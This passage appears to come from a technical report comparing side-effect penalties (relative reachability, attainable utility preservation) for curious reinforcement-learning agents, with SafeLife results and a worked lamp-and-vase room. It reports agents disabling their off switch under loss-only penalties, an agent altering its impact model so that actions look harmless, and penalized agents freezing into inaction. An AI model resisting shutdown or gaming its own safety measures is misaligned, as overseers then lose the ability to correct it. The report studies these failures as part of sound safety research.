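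The method of estimating R starts from the assumption that no state can be reached from any other, and adds routes as the agent travels them. When a curious agent opens a door for the first time, it has never closed it, so the estimate treats the opening as irreversible. Early in training, the penalty would therefore be too high for actions the agent has not yet learned to undo.

### Attainable utility preservation

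Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures what the agent could still achieve instead of which states it could still reach. The designer supplies n auxiliary rewards, which the agent never receives and which serve only as measuring instruments. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

(λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The comparison always starts from the current state, so this is a stepwise inaction baseline.

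In an example with the same vase, the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with the vase on shelf A, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent does nothing, it can still get a discounted total of 10. If it moves the vase to B, it can get 9.1, which is 0.9 less than doing nothing, because it could put the vase back a step later. If it breaks the vase, it can get only 1, which is 9 less.

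Few designers would know to include a reward for vases on shelf A. In small gridworlds, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and about five were enough to keep the agent from jamming the box in the level that had one. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. An agent that breaks equipment becomes less able to achieve many goals at once, so a randomly chosen goal will often be among them.

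Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalizes gains in what an agent can achieve. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that lets people shut it down, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from resisting shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a gridworld with the inaction baseline, where agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any difference did not.

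However, the one-step formula can miss such a gain. If the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it acts, it can wait one step and still disable the switch. The formula therefore counts disabling it now as a gain of only one step, and the penalty is 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount that Turner and colleagues used. Their simplest agent disabled the switch. The version that compared futures several idle steps ahead was designed to catch this.

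### AUP in SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, where random auxiliary rewards for every state would have been too hard to learn. It used a single auxiliary reward instead, a number that a network produced by compressing images of the game and that wasn't chosen to provide information about green cells.

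The experiments compared AUP with four other agents. Two had no penalty, one trained with PPO and the other with DQN. A third was penalized for differences from the starting state, much as in the original SafeLife tests. The fourth was AUP with a random formula in place of the compression network. The tasks were removing red cells and three versions of adding cells to goal areas. The table compares AUP with PPO, the learning method it was built on.

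| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, easy | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Removing cells, easy | About the same | About 75% |
| Adding cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Adding cells, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

In the three tasks without spawners, the agent penalized for differences from the starting state earned less reward than AUP. It did less damage than AUP in two of them, and both did well in the third. With spawners, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP therefore did best where the world changed by itself, which is also where the simpler penalty had led agents to act against the spawners. The random formula also did surprisingly well there, cutting side effects by 48%, but it helped little elsewhere.

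These figures come from the levels the agents trained on, eight at a time. When Turner and colleagues trained on more levels, side effects tended to rise, though AUP still did less damage than PPO. The main tests ended with the penalty strength, λ, at 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

The figures also cover only trained agents, so they leave out any damage done during training. An AUP agent needs experience before it can estimate what its actions put at risk. It acted at random for the first 100,000 steps to collect images for the compression network, then spent the next million learning to obtain the auxiliary reward. The penalty then started at λ = 0.001 and rose slowly. More than a fifth of the five million steps therefore carried no penalty, and Turner and colleagues warn that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during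 training.

This order suits a simulator that can restart a level, but not a curious robot, which would do much of its exploring before any penalty applied. Switching the penalty on sooner wouldn't help by itself, because the values used to calculate it would still be mostly guesswork.

### What a look costs

The penalties differ in how they treat changes the agent can undo, but all are meant not to penalize the agent for only observing.

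| Penalty | Reversible change | Irreversible change | Looking, if the state is fully known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells that differ from the start | Full charge, refunded when undone | Full charge | Free |
| Relative reachability, no discount | Free | Charge grows with the states lost | Free |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Small charge | Charge grows with the states lost | Free, apart from movement |
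| AUP | Usually a small charge | Usually a large charge | Free, apart from movement |

The last column holds for the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues, where the agent receives the true state of the world at every step. The formulas therefore measure what an agent could do if it knew everything relevant about the present. Looking without changing the state leads to the same state as doing nothing, so the difference is exactly zero.

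AUP can still penalize an agent for walking somewhere to look, because the agent's position is part of the state. Turner and colleagues found that AUP substantially penalized movement at low discount factors. Their theory gives an upper bound on the effect at the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife. If the agent can get back in one step, the total discounted reward it can expect, for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, can have changed by at most 1. The limit is about 8.8 if it needs ten steps to get back, and 33.3 if it can never get back.

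Looking incurs no penalty in these tests, but that is weak evidence about curiosity because there was nothing to find out. SafeLife is only a slightly better test. The agent saw a 25-by-25-cell window centred on itself, and the standard test levels measure 26 by 26, so a window of that size covers more than nine-tenths of a level. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable worlds, where an agent has to look around to know what is there.

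The auxiliary reward in SafeLife also came from images rather than a complete description of the level. If the image moves with the agent, a few steps can change the auxiliary reward while everything else stays where it was. The agent can usually walk back, so the penalty should be small. Values that depend on images can also make the penalty too small, since damage outside the image may not affect them.

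A third possibility is to calculate the penalty from what the agent believes. Turner's first proposal for AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), comes close to this. It defines auxiliary goals over the agent's history of actions and observations, and the agent uses its own model to predict how well it could meet them. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to open whichever of two boxes holds a prize, with a single attempt allowed. If the agent can peek into a box now or later, it could achieve the goal with certainty either way, so peeking now incurs no penalty. If the peephole is about to close, an agent that waits would have to guess. Peeking now raises its chance of success from 0.5 to 1, and AUP penalizes that gain even though the agent has touched nothing.

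In its ideal form, the proposal includes every computable goal. Turner proves that an agent then cannot change its prospects for its own goal without also changing its prospects for at least one other goal. If the agent's own goal is to learn, any look that improves its prospects compared with waiting will therefore be penalized. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but the result shows that whether an agent can look without penalty depends on the chosen goals and inputs, not on AUP as such.

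Relative reachability would behave more strangely if a designer applied it to states of belief. Reading a letter would be irreversible, because an agent that cannot forget can never return to not knowing what the letter says. The penalty would apply to every fact the agent learned, much as it applies to breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues do not propose this, and a designer who wants to leave observation unpenalized has good reason to keep beliefs out of the formula. But an agent that sees only part of the world has no direct access to its true state, so the penalty has to be computed from an estimate.

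In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) hide the agent's true objective from it until later. They show that the best policy trades off present reward against the ability to carry out a range of future tasks. Not knowing the objective is a different problem from not knowing facts about the world, such as what is in a closed room.

### Recent uses

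Recent work has mostly used the ideas behind these penalties for other purposes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's auxiliary values with scores from any group of overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as failures occur.

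For software agents, researchers tend to grade individual commands. *Ajar* (2026) weights an unauthorised command by whether its effect can be undone and by how far the effect reaches, citing relative reachability for the measure of reach. *SoK* (2025), a review of how language-model agents receive permissions, describes an irreversibility score that is highest for sending an email or deleting logs and lowest for repeatable reads. A separate score covers the sensitivity of the data, so a read that changes almost nothing may still score high if the data is sensitive.

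Other designers avoid a general measure of impact. *RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can check. In its tests, an agent with such a penalty and no reward for results never completed a task, whatever the random starting point. The paper calls this the "inaction trap". The SafeLife agents with large values of λ had much the same problem. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language model worked out from simple warnings that it should push a box from the west, not the north. Using warnings takes less computation than comparing billions of states, but somebody has to know enough to issue them.

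*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP preserves the agent's own options. This often preserves other people's options too, since nobody can use a broken machine. But an agent could deprive a person of something without incurring a penalty if none of the agent's auxiliary rewards depends on it.

No published experiment seems to have added a curiosity reward to relative reachability or AUP, in SafeLife or anywhere else. All five agents in the AUP study were trained to earn the game's points, and a randomly acting agent collected AUP's first images. The robot hand is still the closest case, but its penalty was for force rather than lasting effects. For now, the only way to predict how a curious agent would behave under either penalty is to work through the formulas.

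## One room worked through: each curiosity reward with two impact penalties

In a small enough room, anyone can work through the formulas by hand. The room below is this report's own invention, and nobody has trained an agent in it. It contains a lamp, which is off or on, and a vase, which is whole or broken, so it has four states. The agent starts with the lamp off and the vase whole. It has five actions:

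| Action | What the agent observes | Effect on the room |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | The room as it stands | None |
| LOOK | A gauge that reads 0 or 1 | None |
| FLIP | The lamp in its other position | The lamp switches, and a second FLIP switches it back |
| SMASH | The broken vase and the colour of its clay, red or grey | The vase breaks for good |
| ROLL | One of four random digits, which flashes up and vanishes | None |

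The gauge's reading and the clay's colour never change. The agent initially considers all readings equally likely and all colours equally likely. It knows everything else about the room, including how the switch works and the odds of the digits. LOOK is like reading the open letter, and SMASH is like cutting open the sealed one. ROLL is like the display in the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, a source of randomness from which the agent can learn nothing more.

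### What each action earns

The table gives the reward for using an action once and then for repeating it immediately, always from a fresh start.

| Reward | LOOK | FLIP | SMASH | ROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of observations | 1, then 0.71 | 1, then 0.71 | 1, then 0.71 | 1, then 0.93 |
| Count of world states | 0.71, then 0.58 | 1, then 0.71 | 1, then 0.71 | 0.71, then 0.58 |
| Surprise, in bits | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 2 |
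| Information gain, in bits | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Change | 0, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

The starting position counts as one visit. LOOK and ROLL don't change the room, so after either action the agent is in the starting state for the second time, and the state counter's reward is 1/√2, or 0.71. WAIT gives 0.71 under both the state and observation counters and nothing under the other rewards. The observation counter's reward for a second ROLL averages 0.93, because the digit is new three times out of four. Surprise is 1 bit for a reading with probability 1/2 and 2 bits for a digit with probability 1/4. The change reward is the number of objects that change.

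LOOK earns only observation-seeking novelty, and FLIP earns only world-altering novelty. SMASH produces both, and it is the only action that earns something from every reward. An agent rewarded for information gain and an agent rewarded for change both break the vase, the first to learn what colour the clay already was and the second because breaking it is a change.

The rewards differ more in a larger room. With ten gauges and ten lamps, an information-gain agent can earn 10 bits in total from LOOK, and further reading earns nothing. A state counter can visit 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lamp settings while the vase is whole. If it flips the lamps in the right order, it can reach a new setting with each of 1,023 flips and earn 1 each time. Another gauge would add one bit to the information-gain agent's total, while another lamp would double the number of settings the state counter can visit.

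### Relative reachability at two weights

Relative reachability measures how many states an action puts out of reach, compared with doing nothing. After WAIT, the agent can still reach all four states. The same is true after FLIP, LOOK and ROLL, so without a discount the penalty for each is 0. After SMASH, the agent can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so it has lost two of the four and the penalty is 0.5.

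The designer multiplies this penalty by a weight and subtracts it from the curiosity reward. For information gain, the results are:

| Action | Information gain | Penalty | Net at weight 1 | Net at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FLIP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SMASH | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| ROLL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At weight 1, the agent reads the gauge and breaks the vase. At weight 3, it reads the gauge and leaves the vase alone. The break-even weight is 2.

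Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain what the weight should achieve. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase with little delay, so the penalty should outweigh the gain from walking through it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. The colour of the clay is like the omelette, because the agent can learn it only by breaking something. But people who ask for an omelette have already decided that it is worth breaking eggs for, whereas an information-gain reward is 1 bit for any unknown with two equally likely answers, whether or not anyone cares about the answer.

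The first SMASH earns 1 from each of the five rewards, so its immediate net value at a given weight is always the same. Over a long run without discounting, however, the agents behave differently:

| Reward | What the agent mostly does | Vase at weight 1 | Vase at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of observations | Spreads its time over everything it can see | Broken eventually | Broken eventually |
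| Count of world states | Flips the lamp | Broken eventually | Broken eventually |
| Surprise | Rolls | Whole | Whole |
| Information gain | Reads the gauge, then runs out of harmless things to learn | Broken | Whole |
| Change | Flips the lamp | Whole | Whole |

The state counter breaks the vase because this gives it two new states to visit. If it takes 99 actions and only flips the lamp, it visits two states 50 times each and earns about 24.5. If it flips the lamp 49 times, breaks the vase and flips the lamp another 49 times, it visits four states 25 times each and earns about 33.6. The gain is about 9, while the penalty at weight 3 is 1.5. The gain keeps growing with the number of actions, so for any fixed weight, a long enough run makes breaking the vase worthwhile. The same applies to the observation counter, but it needs a longer run because the gauge and the digits give it other things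 to count. With a discount below one, total reward has a ceiling, so a high enough weight would protect the vase.

The surprise agent spares the vase by accident. ROLL earns 2 bits every time and SMASH earns 1 bit once, so breaking the vase would waste a turn. It never reads the gauge either, for the same reason. Without ROLL, it would break the vase at weight 1. The change agent has no reason to prefer SMASH to FLIP, and any positive weight makes it choose FLIP. This depends on how the designer measures change. If breaking the vase counted as a change of 5 and switching the lamp as a change of 1, the agent would break the vase at any weight below 8.

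Relative reachability barely discourages the change agent from switching the lamp forever, even if someone in the room is trying to sleep. With a discount of 0.9, each FLIP has a penalty of about 0.05, so a flip that earns 1 is worthwhile unless the penalty's weight exceeds 21.

### Three vases instead of one

At weight 3, the information-gain agent leaves a single vase alone. Suppose the room has three vases, each with its own unknown colour of clay. Breaking the first puts half of the room's states out of reach. Breaking the second halves what remains, and so does breaking the third. If the baseline is what would have happened without the latest action, the penalties are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125:

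| Vase | Information gain | Penalty × 3 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Third | 1 | 0.375 | +0.625 |
| All three | 3 | 2.625 | +0.375 |

An agent that plans only one step ahead stops before the first vase, but one that plans further ahead breaks all three. The total penalty can never exceed the weight, because the agent cannot lose more than all of the states, while each extra vase adds another bit of reward. Protecting ten vases would require a weight just over 10.

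Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps using human feedback. In this room, that could make the penalty for breaking the last whole vase as large as the penalty for breaking the first. But someone would then have to say which states matter, which a general penalty is meant to avoid.

### Attainable utility preservation and the price of a reading

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares how well the agent could meet certain auxiliary goals after an action with how well it could meet them after WAIT. Suppose there are two such goals, each worth 1 point. One is to deliver the whole vase on the next step. The other is to name the gauge's bit, with only one attempt allowed. Delivering and naming are extra actions used only to calculate the penalty. The discount is 0.9, so a point one step later is worth 0.9 and a point two steps later is worth 0.81.

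After WAIT, the agent could deliver the vase on the next step, so the vase goal is worth 0.9. For the bit, guessing on the next step is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but reading the gauge first and naming the bit a step later is worth 0.81.

SMASH reduces the value of the vase goal from 0.9 to 0 and leaves the bit goal at 0.81, so the average change over the two goals is 0.9/2 = 0.45. LOOK doesn't change the vase goal, but it lets the agent name the bit one step sooner, which raises the bit goal from 0.81 to 0.9. The average change is 0.09/2 = 0.045.

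Now suppose the gauge is about to go dark, so the agent can read it only on this step. After WAIT, the agent would have to guess, so the bit goal is worth 0.45. After LOOK, the goal is worth 0.9, so the penalty for LOOK is (0.9 − 0.45)/2 = 0.225, half the penalty for breaking the vase.

| Action | Vase goal: after WAIT → after action | Bit goal: after WAIT → after action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
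| FLIP or ROLL | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0 |
| SMASH | 0.9 → 0 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.45 |
| LOOK, gauge stays readable | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.81 → 0.9 | 0.045 |
| LOOK, last chance to read | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.45 → 0.9 | 0.225 |
| LOOK, values assume the bit is known | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 |

The last row follows the published gridworld experiments. If the calculation treats the gauge's bit as already known, the agent could report it equally well after WAIT or LOOK.

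The other rows for LOOK take the agent's ignorance into account. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) sets out the standard method. A partly informed agent's belief is the probability it gives to each possible state. This belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for planning, so values can depend on beliefs instead of states. LOOK changes the agent's belief about the gauge from one half to certainty, which makes the agent better at achieving a goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list adapting impact measures to partly observed worlds as future research.

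### Whether learning should cost anything

LOOK has a penalty because AUP uses the absolute difference, which counts gains in ability as well as losses. If a designer counted only losses, LOOK would have no penalty and SMASH would still have a penalty of 0.45. But AUP counts gains to discourage an agent from resisting shutdown, and some knowledge raises a similar concern. An agent that learns the combination of a bank vault can do much more than before, even though it has moved nothing.

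In 2022, Turner and colleagues tried a version of the penalty without the absolute value, so that gains in ability reduced the agent's reward and losses increased it. In two gridworlds, the agent behaved exactly as it did with the ordinary penalty. In the lamp-and-vase room, this version would give the agent a reward of 0.45 for breaking the vase, because breaking it reduces the agent's ability. Turner and colleagues describe the choice between the versions as more an art than a science.

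The penalty for LOOK depends on how many auxiliary goals involve the gauge. If only one goal in a hundred did, the last-chance reading would have a penalty of 0.0045 instead of 0.225, but the information gain would still be 1 bit. An agent choosing between two last-chance readings would therefore prefer the one that helps with fewer goals, so the penalty can steer its curiosity towards useless facts.

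With some sets of auxiliary goals, the penalty for reading the gauge is larger than the penalty for breaking the vase. Suppose seven of ten goals are to name the gauge's bit and three are to deliver the vase. A last-chance LOOK then has a penalty of 7 × 0.45/10 = 0.315, and SMASH has a penalty of 3 × 0.9/10 = 0.27.

### Finding a weight that works

With the original two goals, a weight between about 2.2 and 4.4 makes the agent read the gauge and spare the vase, as a designer would want. Each action earns 1 bit, so SMASH stops being worthwhile above a weight of 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and the last-chance LOOK above 1/0.225, or about 4.4. If the gauge stays readable, the upper limit rises to about 22.

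Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent becomes effective. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely. This can happen in the room when the gauge is about to go dark. At a weight of 5, the agent neither reads the gauge nor breaks the vase, but if the designer tries 2 next, it does both.

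Lindner and colleagues add that the weight generally also has to convert units. If the information-gain reward were measured in nats instead of bits, a SMASH would be worth 0.69 instead of 1. The break-even weight for relative reachability would fall from 2 to about 1.4, even though the room and the agent's knowledge would be the same.

Turner and colleagues' original version of AUP solves part of this problem. It divides the total change in the auxiliary goals' values by their total value after doing nothing. In the room with a permanently readable gauge, that total value is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the penalty is 0.53 for SMASH and 0.053 for LOOK. Making every goal worth 10 points instead of 1 would leave both penalties unchanged. But the designer must still decide how many bits a given loss of ability is worth.

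### What depends on the room's simplicity

A room with four states may prove little about a house, and many of the numbers depend on how the example describes the room. The penalty for SMASH is 0.5 because the example counts only the states of the lamp and the vase. If it also counted both possible gauge readings and both colours of clay, there would be sixteen states, though the agent could reach only four of them. Breaking the vase would then remove two of the sixteen states, so the penalty would be 0.125 and the break-even weight would be 8 instead of 2.

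The penalty also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were a world in which the agent never acted, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.5 for the broken vase on every later step instead of only once. At weight 1, two steps would cancel the bit it gained.

Other results depend on what the agent knows and can do. FLIP yields no information because the agent already understands the switch. If it thought the switch equally likely to work or not, the first FLIP would be worth 1 bit. ROLL yields none because the digit vanishes, unlike a thrown die that stays on the table. SMASH is tempting because nothing else in the room reveals the colour of the clay. If the agent had already read the colour on a card left by the potter, it would gain nothing from breaking the vase, and any positive penalty weight would protect the vase.

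Three results hold for a room of any size. Relative reachability without a discount never penalises a change that the agent can fully undo, however large. Information gain does not distinguish a fact that the agent can read from one that it can learn only by destroying something. If AUP's values depend on the agent's beliefs, AUP penalises learning whenever it leaves the agent better able to meet an auxiliary goal than waiting would.

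A larger world would also add difficulties that the room leaves out. Neither penalty distinguishes good changes from bad ones, except through the states or goals that the designer chooses. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose control system is penalized for the mass of waste the plant produces. The system might choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste. Similarly, relative reachability penalizes SMASH by 0.5 whether the vase is an heirloom or a cracked pot that its owner meant to throw away.

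In this room, the agent also has a perfect model of what it can undo. Naiff and Goel stress that a real agent has to calculate its impact with an imperfect model, and that it may have an incentive to alter that model until its actions appear harmless. An accidental error in the model can also lead the agent to do damage. Suppose the agent thinks it could mend a broken vase with probability p. The penalty for SMASH is then (1 − p)/2, and at weight 3 the net reward is 1 − 1.5(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is greater than one third. An agent that thinks it has a 50% chance of mending the vase will therefore break it, even if the vase can't be mended.
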